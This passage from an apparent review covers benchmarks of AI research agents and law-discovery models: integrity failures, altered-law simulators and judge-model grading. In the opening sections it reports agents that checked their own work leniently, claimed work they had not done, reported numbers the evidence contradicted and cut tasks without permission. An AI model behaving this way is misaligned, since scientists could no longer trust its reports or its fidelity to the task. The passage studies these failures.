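The other five agents passed between 44% and 67% of the direction-specific items. Under strict grading, missing one item counts the same as missing twenty, so every agent scored zero despite large differences between them. GPT-6 Astra came much closer to a usable paper than a reader would guess from the main score.

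Some projects may be impossible. Nobody has carried them out, so nobody knows whether a method with the required accuracy exists. This could explain some of the 83 submissions that missed a scientific target, but not most of the other failures. In 128 submissions, required files or records were missing or inadequate, and 120 didn't follow the required method or procedure. The instructions stated these requirements, and meeting them mostly takes care rather than a discovery.

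Some submissions had more than one kind of integrity failure. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have done work that it hadn't. Only two presented hard-coded values as if the program had calculated them.

### How the agents went wrong

Lee and colleagues read the full working records of 64 randomly chosen submissions and found three recurring habits. The most common, in 58 submissions, was that the agent checked its own work leniently. In one case, Claude Fable 5 had planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the program that launched the experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished, using the first program's list of experiments. The check found 41 of 41 complete because the list omitted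 the four missing experiments. The agent continued to rely on this result in its later reviews.

In 34 submissions, the agent noticed it had missed a requirement but reported this instead of fixing it. GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the existing one when trained on 80% of the data but did worse when trained on all of the data. The new method also missed its efficiency target and did worse on all three additional materials. The agent put considerable effort into improving the method, then acknowledged these problems and wrote the paper anyway.

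That behaviour is easier to defend than the missing experiments. Scientists also publish negative results, and an honest account of a failed method can be valuable. Lee and colleagues object to the agent giving up on a goal that the scientist had set, rather than to the negative finding. It is hard to know whether the agent gave up too early when nobody has reached the goal.

The third habit, in 21 submissions, was to reduce the task without permission, for example by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison.

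Longer runs did not clearly produce better papers. GPT-6 Astra's typical run took 1.3 hours, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's took 19.5 hours and scored far worse, though this mostly reflects differences between the agents. When Lee and colleagues compared runs by the same agent on different projects, they found no clear link between running time and quality. But harder projects may take longer, so this comparison can't show whether giving an agent more time on the same project would improve its paper.

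### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined the published files and found that, despite the large number of integrity failures, the agents had mostly not invented their results. They traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Forty-five were settings rather than results, or errors in extracting the numbers. Of the remaining 211, 158 had a proper source in the agent's files, 47 were in the files but belonged to something else, and six were missing altogether. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers were real values from the wrong source.

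One paper reported an error of 0.045 for a new method, but the number was a standard deviation from a different experiment. Another reported that a method increased the number of quantum operations by a factor of 1.57. In the agent's files, 1.57 was the number of seconds one step had taken.

This finding covers only part of the integrity problem, because an agent can report every measurement correctly and still give a false account of its experiments. Alfaqeeh and colleagues left out whole numbers, since most are counts or dates, so their sample can't include a claim of ten runs when the agent did nine. The judge found such errors, including a paper that described 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320.

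Misplaced numbers are also hard to detect automatically. A program that merely looked for each number somewhere in the agent's files accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a checker that also compares the context. If C is the set of words around the number in the paper and E is the set of words attached to a matching value in the files, the score is:

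s = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

The score is high when the two sets share many words. The checker then creates up to ten decoys by slightly changing the number's last digits, and scores each the same way. It certifies the original number only if that number scores at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy. In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 matched an entry labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits" and passed. An encoder's result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the checker didn't certify it.

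In the hand-labelled sample, 78 of the 85 numbers that the checker certified had a proper source. But the checker certified only about a quarter of all the results, and most of those it left out were also properly sourced. Given the same evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 95% of the properly sourced numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. The checker is therefore better for deciding which numbers a reader can rely on, and the model is more useful for sorting the rest before a person looks at them.

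The checker certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but no more than 17% for any other agent. The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from only four papers. The checker certified just 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers, which is surprising because the judge had rated its integrity slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol's. The judge looked at only a few main numbers in each paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect Opus 5.5 reported those correctly and was less careful with the rest, but they would need a larger sample of its papers to be sure.

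They also tested the judge, GPT-6 Astra, which had graded its own submissions and come first. Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 submissions with the same instructions and rubrics. It passed 12 on integrity, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Both judges found the fewest integrity failures in OpenAI's agents, followed by Anthropic's and then the open-weight models, so favouritism is unlikely to explain GPT-6 Astra's lead. Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

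Alfaqeeh and colleagues did not establish which judge was right about the submissions where they disagreed. The count of 114 integrity failures therefore depends on the choice of judge, and might have been far lower with a more lenient one. A judge who was more lenient only on integrity would still not have found a fully successful paper, because no submission fully met the scientist's standard.

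## Altered laws, simulated worlds and hidden discoveries

Benchmark designers can also make an answer new by changing the world the question is about. If gravity in a simulation weakens with distance at an unfamiliar rate, no earlier paper can have reported that rate, so a model has to measure it. The designers wrote the law, so they know the correct answer, whereas an open problem may not have one.

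### Gravity with a different exponent

LLM-SRBench, a 2025 benchmark, has 239 problems in which a model must find the formula behind a table of data. For 111 of them, the designers rewrote known equations. One could, for example, rearrange Newton's law of gravity to give the distance between two bodies instead of the force. A model that remembers the law could then solve the problem with algebra, without using the data. The other 128 problems use synthetic equations, which prevent this kind of recall. Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) object in *NewtonBench* that those equations don't correspond to anything in nature.

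Their own benchmark keeps real laws but changes their structure. Newton's law gives the force between two masses, m₁ and m₂, at a distance r:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

One altered version is:

F = G′ m₁m₂ / r^1.5

The new constant G′ has different units from G, so that both sides of the equation still have the same units.

In the simplest form of this task, the model is told that the inputs are two masses and a distance and that the output is a force. It can run up to 10 rounds of experiments with up to 20 measurements per round, choosing the masses and distance for each measurement. It must then submit a short program that calculates the force. The answer counts as correct if its formula has the right form, even if the value of G′ is wrong.

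A model could find the exponent by keeping the masses fixed and doubling the distance. Under Newton's law, the force would fall to 0.25 of its earlier value. Here it falls to about 0.35, which is 1 divided by 2^1.5. If the force is F₁ at distance r₁ and F₂ at distance r₂, the exponent is:

n = ln(F₁/F₂) / ln(r₂/r₁)

A few more measurements would show how the force depends on each mass, so 200 are more than enough for a model that checks this.

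The harder versions change more of the law. One squares the product of the masses, and the next replaces the product with a sum, giving G′(m₁ + m₂)² / r^1.5. Zheng and colleagues made 108 altered laws from 12 originals, including laws of optics, heat and radioactive decay. They put each into three experimental settings, for a total of 324 tasks. The model can measure the target quantity directly only in the simplest setting. In one of the others, it has to find an altered law for the speed of sound but can measure only how long an echo takes to return from a wall. It can first calculate the speed from the known relation that the time is twice the distance divided by the speed.

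GPT-5, the best of the 11 models in the original study, found the right form of the law in 75.9% of tasks. It solved 90% of the easy laws in the simplest setting but only 40% of the hard laws in the most complex one. Adding random errors to the measurements, even at the lowest noise level that Zheng and colleagues tried (0.0001), reduced GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 12% to 16%. Letting the models run code raised GPT-4.1's score from 5.8% to 18.9% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50.6% to 40.9%. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the stronger models used the code to fit a formula that was good enough, then stopped looking for a better one.

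A model can still get much of the answer from memory. Unlike a scientist investigating an unknown force, a model that knows Newton's law starts with a nearly correct formula and all the relevant variables, because the designers added no new ones. It mainly has to find out which part of the formula has changed.

The altered laws are also public, because Zheng and colleagues listed them in their paper, so developers may since have trained models on the answers. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer but small models, and their scores show little sign of such training. Muse-Glimmer-30B scored 66.5%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 46.6% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 37.7%, all below GPT-5's score from a year earlier.

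Yu and colleagues also found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's most common error on NewtonBench was to make a claim that its own measurements did not support. In roughly a quarter of its failures, the model recognised that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis anyway. A program that made it record its hypotheses and the evidence for and against each raised its score to 60.9%. The other two models also improved, so some of the original failures came from poor record-keeping rather than an inability to find the law.

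### Published laws and altered copies

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SciLaws-Bench in September 2026. The benchmark's problems were meant to be less familiar than textbook physics but still based on real data. It has 118 problems from current research in six disciplines and draws on 381 papers, 291 candidate laws and about 8 million data points. Each problem has a real-data version and an altered-law version.

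In the real-data version, the model gets existing measurements and looks for a formula that predicts measurements the researchers have held back. In 66 problems, a single formula with fixed constants has to fit all the data. In the other 52, the formula keeps the same form, but some constants can vary between groups. One of these problems concerns how strongly crystals bend light of different wavelengths. The model works with data on 11 materials, and its formula is tested on three others, with new constants fitted to part of the data for each.

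Nobody knows the best possible formula for real data, so Huang and colleagues score each submission against the best published one. When they measure a formula by its error, E, the score is:

S = 1 − E(model) / (2 × E(published))

For some problems, they use R², the share of the variation that a formula explains:

S = 0.5 + (R²(model) − R²(published)) / (2 × (1 − R²(published)))

Huang and colleagues limited both scores to between 0 and 1. A formula that predicts as well as the best published law earns 0.5, and a perfect one earns 1. If the published law has an average error of 10 units, a formula with an error of 8 scores 0.6, and one with an error of 20 or more scores 0. This standard is slightly harder to meet than it looks, because they chose the best published law by its results on the held-back data, which the model can't see.

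A separate validity score measures whether the formula makes scientific sense. It is the share of rubric conditions the formula meets, such as never giving a negative value where that would be impossible. A formula that hides a table of data points or too many fitted constants gets zero. In a problem about gold nuclei capturing neutrons, Qwen3.7-Max had the best fit of any model, but its formula failed the check for hidden constants and had a second peak that was absent from the data. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also more valid only 53.6% of the time, counting ties as half.

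For the altered-law version, AI agents proposed changes to a published formula, and a judge model selected a plausible one. For example, a formula for how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake might gain a term for the energy that waves lose as they travel. Huang and colleagues fitted the new formula to the real data and used it to build a simulator, adding random errors similar to those in the original measurements. They reduced these errors when needed so that the law explained about 90% of the variation. The model being tested starts with no data and can run ten batches of experiments. On most problems, these batches allow about as many different settings in total as the real dataset contains.

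A judge model then compares the submitted formula with the hidden one and assigns one of five scores. (Its scores agreed with those of five experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.)

| Score | What the model recovered |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing relevant, or the formula doesn't work |
| 0.25 | The relevant variables or the general trend |
| 0.5 | The published formula |
| 0.75 | The published formula and most of the added terms |
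| 1 | The complete altered law |

The two versions of a problem can have very different results, as one about atmospheric carbon dioxide shows. In the simulator, the hidden law was an exponential curve. GPT-5.5 tried an exponential but submitted a quadratic, which scored 0.25. The two curves nearly coincide between 1958 and 2026, the only years the model could measure, but would diverge later. On the real measurements, GPT-5.5 submitted a cubic trend with a seasonal cycle. This scored 0.78, well above the best published formula, although the model did not identify any process that drives the trend.

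These are the average scores of five of the 14 models, as percentages:

| Model | Fit to real data | Validity | Recovery of altered law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51.3 | 82.9 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 80.8 | 58.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.4 | 78.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6 | 56.0 | 33.5 |

GPT-6's fit score near 50 is an average over problems on which it clearly beat the published law and others on which it did worse or failed completely. The score doesn't mean that the model matched the law on most problems.

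### What the models already knew

Huang and colleagues also measured how often the models could produce the published formulas from memory. In this test of cold recall, a model saw the variables' names, units, descriptions and typical ranges, but no data. It made five attempts at each formula, and the formula counted as recalled if at least three attempts had the right form.

Of the 118 laws, 11 were recalled by all 14 models, 61 by only some and 46 by none. The 11 included the Beer–Lambert law, on how much light a solution absorbs, and the Gutenberg–Richter law, on how often earthquakes of different sizes occur. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most, at 44%. GPT-6 recalled 34% of the 118 laws but 76% of those in AI Feynman, an older benchmark of textbook equations.

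| Average across models | Laws that all models recalled | Laws that no model recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best published law on real data | 12% | 36% |
| Recovered at least the published form of an altered law | 92% | 61% |
| Recovered the complete altered law | 12–13% | 12–13% |

The second row is consistent with memory helping with the familiar part of a law, while the third suggests that it doesn't help with the new part. For instance, all 14 models recovered the published form of the Beer–Lambert law, but none found the complete altered version. Full recovery depended much more on the model, ranging from 0% for GPT-4o-mini to 42% for GPT-6. GPT-6 also reached 39% on the laws that no model had recalled, which is good evidence that it can work out structure from data.

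Familiarity with the original law may even have hindered the models. Among attempts that recovered at least the published form, about 13% found the complete law when every model knew the original, compared with about 20% when none did. Models may be more likely to stop once they find a formula they recognise. But every model knew the original for only 11 laws, so the difference could easily come from the particular changes the designers made.

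The first row is harder to interpret. Famous laws have survived a lot of testing, so they are, as expected, difficult to beat. But a published formula that no model has memorized may be a rough fit that nobody has tried very hard to improve.

A model can also fail the recall test when it does know a suitable formula. No model recalled the reference formula for a problem about how much carbon dioxide a material absorbs at different pressures. Yet when GPT-5.5 was given the data, it immediately tried four standard formulas by name (Langmuir, Freundlich, Sips and Tóth) and submitted Tóth's, which narrowly beat the published reference. The model had needed the data to choose among formulas it already knew. The recall test therefore gives a minimum estimate of how much a model draws from memory.

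### Better laws than the one submitted

Models often tried a better formula than the one they submitted. Huang and colleagues used held-back data to score every formula the models tried on the 66 single-formula problems. For GPT-5.4-mini, the best candidate scored 0.14 higher on average than the submitted one. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was only 0.03 to 0.04. Several weaker models found formulas about as good as the leading models' but submitted worse ones.

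Part of this gap is unavoidable. If someone tries ten formulas, the one that turns out to perform best on new data will usually beat the one they would have chosen beforehand. In a problem about how electric charge is spread within a proton, for example, GPT-5.4-mini had measurements up to 1.83 on the horizontal scale and had to predict values as far as 5.85. Several of the formulas it tried fit the measurements about equally well, but their predictions at 5.85 ranged from 0.09 to 1.02. The measurements could not settle the choice, so the model had to rely on what it knew of the physics. It picked a formula whose prediction was near the middle of that range and scored 0.44, the third-best result among 14 models, eight of which scored zero.

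In another experiment, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini attempt each problem 20 times independently, then choose one answer from each group of five. In 60% of the groups, another answer was better than the chosen one on either fit or validity and at least as good on the other. In those groups, the model wasn't giving up accuracy for a more sensible formula.

### Old laws, recent laws and altered versions of both

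SciLaws-Bench uses different data and scores for its two versions, so the versions are hard to compare directly. *SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) puts original and altered laws into otherwise identical simulations. It uses 20 classical laws and 24 relations from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026. The simulations have no random noise, and each model tries every task with no data, with a fixed set of four observations, and with experiments it chooses.

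Zhao and colleagues count success in two ways. Under the weak standard, every prediction on a hidden set of inputs must be accurate to within a set tolerance. The strict standard also requires the submitted formula to match the true one exactly. The results for GPT-6 Astra, when it had no candidate formulas to choose from, are:

| Law | Accurate with no data | Accurate with own experiments | Exact formula with own experiments |
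|---|---|---|---|
| Classical, original | 56.7% | 100% | 63.3% |
| Classical, altered | 0% | 95.0% | 1.7% |
| Recent, original | 23.6% | 100% | 19.4% |
| Recent, altered | 0% | 98.6% | 16.7% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that familiar knowledge hinders models when a law changes. The last column gives this some support, because altering a classical law reduced exact matches from 63.3% to one in 60 attempts, while altering a recent one made little difference. But a model that kept using the old law would also make bad predictions, and GPT-6 Astra's were accurate 95% of the time, so it had clearly detected the change and fitted a formula to it.

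The large drop probably reflects the test as well as the model. Some altered classical laws are more complicated than the originals because they contain added correction terms. The strict standard also rejects many answers even when the task supplies the formula. In a separate version, the model received both laws in a single expression and only had to determine which one applied. GPT-6 Astra's predictions were accurate in at least 95% of these tasks, but it met the strict standard in only 80% to 85% of the tasks with classical laws and 44% to 49% of those with recent laws. The 1.7% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model understood an altered law.

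Without any observations, GPT-6 Astra predicted the results accurately in 23.6% of attempts (see table), using only the task description and what it had learned in training. The relations came from papers published after its stated training cutoff, so some of them evidently follow from older physics. Altering the relations removed this advantage completely.

Choosing their own experiments helped some models and hurt others. GPT-6 Astra predicted altered recent laws accurately in 42% of attempts with the four fixed observations and 99% with its own experiments. GPT-5.6 Terra fell from 64% to 26% on the original recent laws when it had to choose its own experiments. The rules may explain part of that drop. A model running its own experiments must state its confidence in each hypothesis and can submit only when its confidence in one passes a threshold. Breaking this rule counts as a failure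 even if the formula is right.

### Worlds with hidden parts

In all these benchmarks, the model is given the variables that matter. Scientists often have to work these out themselves, and some discoveries come from finding something that nobody had thought to include. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this in 22 simulated worlds. Some have an unusual force law, while others contain invisible particles, an extra dimension or a force that changes over time. The model is told only that the physics may differ from our own.

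The model explores each world by releasing particles and recording where they go, with random errors of about 5%. It then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts the motion. To pass, the predictions must have a normalised error below 10%, and a judge model must score the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1. The explanation requirement prevents a flexible formula from passing just because it fits the data.

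Claude Opus 4.7 was the best of 11 models, passing 26% of worlds on a single attempt and half within five attempts. GPT-5.5 made more accurate predictions but passed only 36% within five attempts. Its explanations stopped improving after about four rounds of experiments, while Claude Opus 4.7's kept getting better. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 settled on a law early and then refined the numbers. Both models did better when they chose their experiments than when a program placed the particles at random.

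The leading models consistently failed in worlds with hidden structure, such as invisible particles or extra dimensions. Wiemann and colleagues attribute most failures to too little experimentation. In one case, a model missed that the force varied over time because it took measurements at too few points in time. This is a more basic problem than choosing the wrong exponent, since fitting can't reveal a change that the model never observed.

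Memory helps a model less here than in NewtonBench, but it still helps. Physicists have studied forces that fade exponentially with distance, and dark matter is widely known, so a model can draw on such ideas as possible explanations to test. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that the worlds are unusual rather than truly novel. They have kept 11 of the 22 worlds private, so a future model should not be able to learn those answers from the paper.

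These results date from the spring of 2026, and newer models may do better. Yu and colleagues found that their record-keeping program raised the share of worlds that Gemini 3.7 Flash passed in three attempts from 18% to 36%. But the model's average explanation score fell slightly, so the program did not improve its understanding in every respect.

Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025) vary how much prior knowledge a model gets about the simulated physics problems in *PhysGym*. If its score falls sharply without the helpful descriptions, it was probably relying on recognising the problem. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) changes one physical law in each of fourteen scenes, and includes as a control an ordinary room with three balls and a grey tile that does nothing. A model that has learned to expect strange physics might invent a role for the tile.

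SciGym applies the same approach to biology. It simulates networks of biochemical reactions, and a language model runs virtual experiments to work out which reactions are missing. The networks come from models published by biologists, so a language model that recognises a well-known pathway may be able to identify the missing reactions without running any experiments.

### From the simulator to real research

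The paired problems in SciLaws-Bench offer some evidence on whether success in a simulator carries over to real data. Across the 14 models, those that recovered more of the altered laws also tended to find better formulas for real data, with a correlation of 0.83. Within GPT-6's results, however, the correlation between the two versions of a problem was only 0.06, so whether it recovered an altered law barely predicted how well it would do on the real measurements behind that law.

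Progress between models was also uneven. GPT-6 scored 14.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on recovering altered laws. Its lead on fitting real data was 1.2 points, small enough to be due to chance.

The skill may still transfer despite this result. The two versions measure different things, since a formula can predict well without having the right structure. The simulator also always has a complete and fairly simple law to find, whereas the best published formula for real measurements may already predict almost as well as the data allow. The remaining variation may be noise or depend on something nobody recorded. Even so, a laboratory should not assume that a model with a much better simulator score will find much better laws in its data.

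Simulators also leave out much of the work of research. An experiment takes seconds, the equipment never breaks, and the model doesn't have to decide whether the question is worth asking. Wiemann and colleagues note that their worlds contain few particles and have no systematic instrument errors. They expect that developers could train models to do better on DiscoverPhysics, but warn that this might not make the models better at science more broadly.

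A model's failure in a simulator is more likely to carry over to real research than its success. If a model keeps a hypothesis that its own clean data contradict, it is unlikely to do better with the messier data of real experiments.

### Hiding a discovery that people have already made

Some test designers keep the real laws of nature and test whether a model can rediscover a published result. This keeps the science realistic, but the answer may be in the model's training text.

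ResearchBench breaks published discoveries into steps. A model has to pick out the earlier work that inspired a paper, combine it with the research question to form a hypothesis, and rank the real hypothesis against alternatives. For Swanson's discovery, the question would be how to treat Raynaud's syndrome, and the inspiration would be the research on fish oil and blood. Testing the steps separately helps show where a model fails. But the model picks the inspiration from a prepared list, which is nearly a closed problem, and ranking, as in BrainBench, requires only recognition. Most of the papers date from 2024, so current models may also remember which ideas the papers combined.

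In AInstein, a language model turns the abstracts of machine-learning papers into problem descriptions, leaving out technical terms that would give away the solutions. The tested model then has to propose a method for each problem. This fixes one weakness of DBench-Bio, where many questions revealed part of the finding. However, the tested model may still know the solution from its training data. If the description asks for a way to process all the words in a sentence at once instead of one after another, any current model will think of the transformer, the design on which most language models are based, because it has read about it thousands of times. A model may also propose a different method that works just as well, so failing to rediscover the original doesn't necessarily mean it failed to solve the problem.

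A more ambitious proposal is to make a trained model unlearn a result and then test whether it can derive it. Deciding what to remove is difficult. To test the fish-oil discovery, researchers would have to erase Swanson's paper, the later trial and any health advice based on them, since a model could work backwards from any of these, but keep the facts about blood viscosity from which Swanson started. The model might recall the answer and appear to derive it if they erased too little, and would fail for lack of the premises if they erased too much. They could check that the model could still state the premises and no longer gave the result when asked directly, but a fact that a model doesn't state may still influence its answers.

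Training a new model only on text from before the discovery avoids this problem, because there is nothing to erase. A model trained on text up to 1985 could try to find the fish-oil link, and one trained on text up to 1911 could try to reach general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Swanson's successors used the same method with their programs.

The dates would need careful checking, since a modern edition of an old book may have an introduction that describes later discoveries. Far less text exists from before 1911 than current models are trained on, so if the model failed, it might be too weak to do physics at all. If it succeeded, the researchers might have helped it, because they know the answer and could steer the model through their questions or pick the best of many replies. Even a success without such help would be evidence only about that specially trained model. The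 models that scientists use have been trained on text about relativity, so nobody can run the same test on them.

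## Grading answers that can be right in different words

A program can check a multiple-choice answer or test whether a formula predicts the right values. Explanations are harder to grade, because two correct ones may share almost no words. Expert referees can grade them, as they did in First Proof, but DBench-Bio tests many models on thousands of questions a month, so it uses a judge model.

### One answer, two marks

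Numbers are the easiest open answers to grade, since the tester only has to decide how large an error to accept. Formulas are a little harder because the same formula can be written in many ways. *SCI-Verifier* (2025), a model built to grade scientific answers, is instructed to compare two formulas algebraically and, if the result is unclear, to compare their values at several points.

For explanations, Yang and colleagues have the judge compare each answer with one reference answer and score it from 1 to 5. An answer gets 4 if its core facts are right but it has minor flaws, such as missing details, and 3 if it is partly correct but has significant errors or omits key information. A rubric instead splits the expected answer into separate conditions.

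Suppose the question is how fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome. The reference answer is "Fish oil makes the blood less viscous and its platelets less likely to clump, so more blood reaches the fingers." A model's answer is "Fish oil thins the blood, so it flows more easily through the narrowed vessels of the fingers. It may also relax the vessel walls."

On the five-point scale, this answer gets 4 if the judge considers the platelets a detail and 3 if the judge considers them key information. A rubric might have three conditions, one each for viscosity, platelets and blood flow. The answer meets two of them, so it scores 67% with partial credit but fails if it must meet all three, as in SciPredict. This rubric has no condition about vessel walls, so the remark about them doesn't affect the score. On the five-point scale, one judge might ignore the remark and another might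 count it as an error.

A rubric makes it easier to see why an answer lost marks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also cites evidence that yes-or-no checklists increase agreement. But somebody still has to choose the rubric's conditions, and a rubric based on one paper has the same gaps as a reference answer based on that paper.

Under either method, the judge has to decide how specific an answer must be. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, an expert reviewed 50 of the judge's verdicts and fully agreed with 49. In the remaining case, the judge had accepted "DNA damage" where the reference specified breaks in double-stranded DNA. The expert called this borderline.

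### Comparing the judge with experts

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposed a way to decide whether a judge model can replace a human grader. At least three people grade the same sample of answers as the model. The researchers then leave out one person at a time and see whether the model or that person comes closer to the others' marks.

For example, three experts give an answer 2, 2 and 3, and the judge gives it 2. When the researchers leave out the third expert, the other two marks are both 2, so the judge is closer. When they leave out the first expert, the judge and that expert have given the same mark. This is a tie, which counts in favour of both. The test produces two main numbers:

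advantage probability = share of answers on which the judge does at least as well as the expert left out, averaged over the experts

winning rate = number of experts the judge beats / number of experts

The judge can beat an expert even if it does slightly worse, because the test makes an allowance for the cost of human work. The researchers calculate how often the expert does at least as well as the judge, then subtract the allowance, which Calderon and colleagues recommend setting at 0.2 when the graders are experts. The judge beats the expert if the rate at which it does at least as well as the expert is significantly higher than the resulting figure. It passes the test if its winning rate, the share of experts it beats, is at least 0.5.

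Yang and colleagues applied this test to DBench-Bio's grading with three experts and obtained a winning rate of 0.90 and an advantage probability of 0.82. The second figure means that, on average, the judge did at least as well as the left-out expert on 82% of the answers. The 0.90 is odd because, with three experts, the winning rate can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, depending on how many of them the judge beats. It may be an average over several runs.

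They also report a value of 0.78 for Gwet's AC1, which measures how well the experts agreed with one another. Like the better-known Cohen's kappa, AC1 corrects for chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa and AC1 estimate chance agreement differently. Suppose two experts each pass five answers out of 100, with no answer passed by both, so they agree only on failing the other 90. Chance agreement is 90.5% under kappa, which gives a score slightly below zero, about what guessing would produce. Under AC1 it is 9.5%, which gives a score of 0.89. AC1 is therefore more stable when most answers get the same mark, but its high score here doesn't show that the experts never agreed on which answers to pass.

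Lopsided marks can distort the Alternative Annotator Test too. In one set of summaries that Calderon and colleagues examined, people gave the top mark for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-v3, a small model, also gave mostly top marks and reached an advantage probability of 0.87, about twice that of the other models. Yet across all the qualities it rated, its marks correlated only 0.12 with people's. If most DBench-Bio answers deserved a 2, a judge that gave nearly everything a 2 could pass in the same way. Ruling this out would require the full distribution of marks.

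With that reservation, the test is good evidence that the judge can replace an expert at comparing an answer with a reference. But the experts made the same comparison, so their agreement with the judge can't show that the reference is complete or the only correct finding.

A judge that passes on one task may fail on another. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) revised the procedure in *AltRA-Test* so that the same people no longer have to grade every item. They tried 18 models as judges on 20 datasets. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 when each used its best prompt.

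Huang and colleagues made a similar check for SciLaws-Bench. Five experts independently graded 135 items for each of three decisions that the benchmark leaves to judge models:

| Decision | Exact agreement | Kappa, judge and experts | Kappa, pairs of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the formula meet a validity condition? | 92% | 0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |
| How much of the altered law did the model recover? | 67% | 0.84 | 0.74–0.90 |
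| Does a formula written from memory match the published one? | 89% | 0.77 | 0.62–0.88 |

The second decision has the lowest exact agreement but the highest kappa because it uses a five-level score and a version of kappa that penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. All but two of the judge's 135 scores were within one level of the experts'.

The comparison slightly favors the judges, because Huang and colleagues compared them with the experts' combined verdict, which is usually steadier than a single expert's. Against individual experts, the judges' kappas ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, which is still close to the agreement between experts. The judge of altered laws also had a more reliable reference than DBench-Bio's judge, because Huang and colleagues built the simulator from the hidden law.

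### Wrong, or different from the paper?

DBench-Bio's question about melatonin and astrocytes comes from an experiment by Rezena, Cioccari and colleagues (2025), in *Melatonin Modulates Astrocyte Inflammatory Response and Nrf2/SIRT1 Signaling Pathways*. They treated astrocytes from adult rats with a high dose of melatonin for 24 hours, then measured the activity of various genes and the levels of several signalling molecules. The model's textbook answer partly matched the findings on NF-kappaB and SIRT1, but the experiment offers less support for its other claims:

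| Model's claim | Result of the experiment |
|---|---|
| Melatonin acts through receptors on the astrocytes | Not tested |
| It reduces reactive oxygen, which stops NLRP3 from triggering inflammation | No significant change in reactive oxygen or in the activity of the NLRP3 gene |
| It boosts GLT-1, which clears the signalling chemical glutamate | Not tested |
| It shifts the cells away from glycolysis | No change in lactate, which glycolysis produces |

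The two untested claims differ from the paper, but the experiment doesn't show that they are wrong. Some evidence counts against the other two, but it comes only from cells in which Rezena and colleagues had not provoked inflammation, so melatonin had little to suppress. The review *Melatonin in Integrative Oncology* reports that melatonin inhibits both NF-kappaB and NLRP3, and the model's answer may well be right for inflamed astrocytes, since the question doesn't specify whether the cells are inflamed.

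A judge that compares the answer with the reference can't tell the untested claims from the doubtful ones, because the reference lists mainly what changed and leaves out the results for reactive oxygen, NLRP3 and lactate.

The reference answer is also weaker than it looks. The question asks how melatonin works, but most of the answer lists which measurements rose or fell. Rezena and colleagues conclude only that melatonin "likely" acts through pathways such as Nrf2/SIRT1, and they didn't block those pathways to see whether melatonin's effect disappeared.

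The reference also includes the rise in IL-6, but another review, *Circadian–immune crosstalk in insomnia disorder*, describes an analysis of clinical trials in which melatonin lowered IL-6. Both results may be correct, since IL-6 can promote or restrain inflammation and the settings were very different. But a model that inferred a fall in IL-6 from the earlier literature would lose marks even though its reasoning was sensible.

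Judges often reject valid alternatives that people have accepted. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), which concerns riddles rather than science, individual judges rejected 25% to 29% of the answers that people had labelled different but valid, but only about 5% of those labelled simply correct. Removing the reference answer doesn't solve the problem. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges without one tend to accept wrong answers, as UQ's validators did.

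### One model in several roles

Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write and filter the questions and reference answers and to grade the tested models, which included DeepSeek-V3.2 itself.

If DeepSeek-V3.2 misread an abstract when writing a reference answer, it could easily repeat the error when filtering, then mark down models that had the science right. The filter is a weak safeguard because none of its three ratings measures whether the reference answer reports the abstract accurately. Only the centrality rating includes the abstract. The biologists who checked the filter rated the same three qualities.

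A second model from another developer might catch some of these mistakes. For *ChemExplain* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, judges from three developers rated the quality of the same 600 questions, and all three agreed closely with human experts. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites a study of more than 350 models in which larger, more accurate models tended to make the same errors, even when from different developers.

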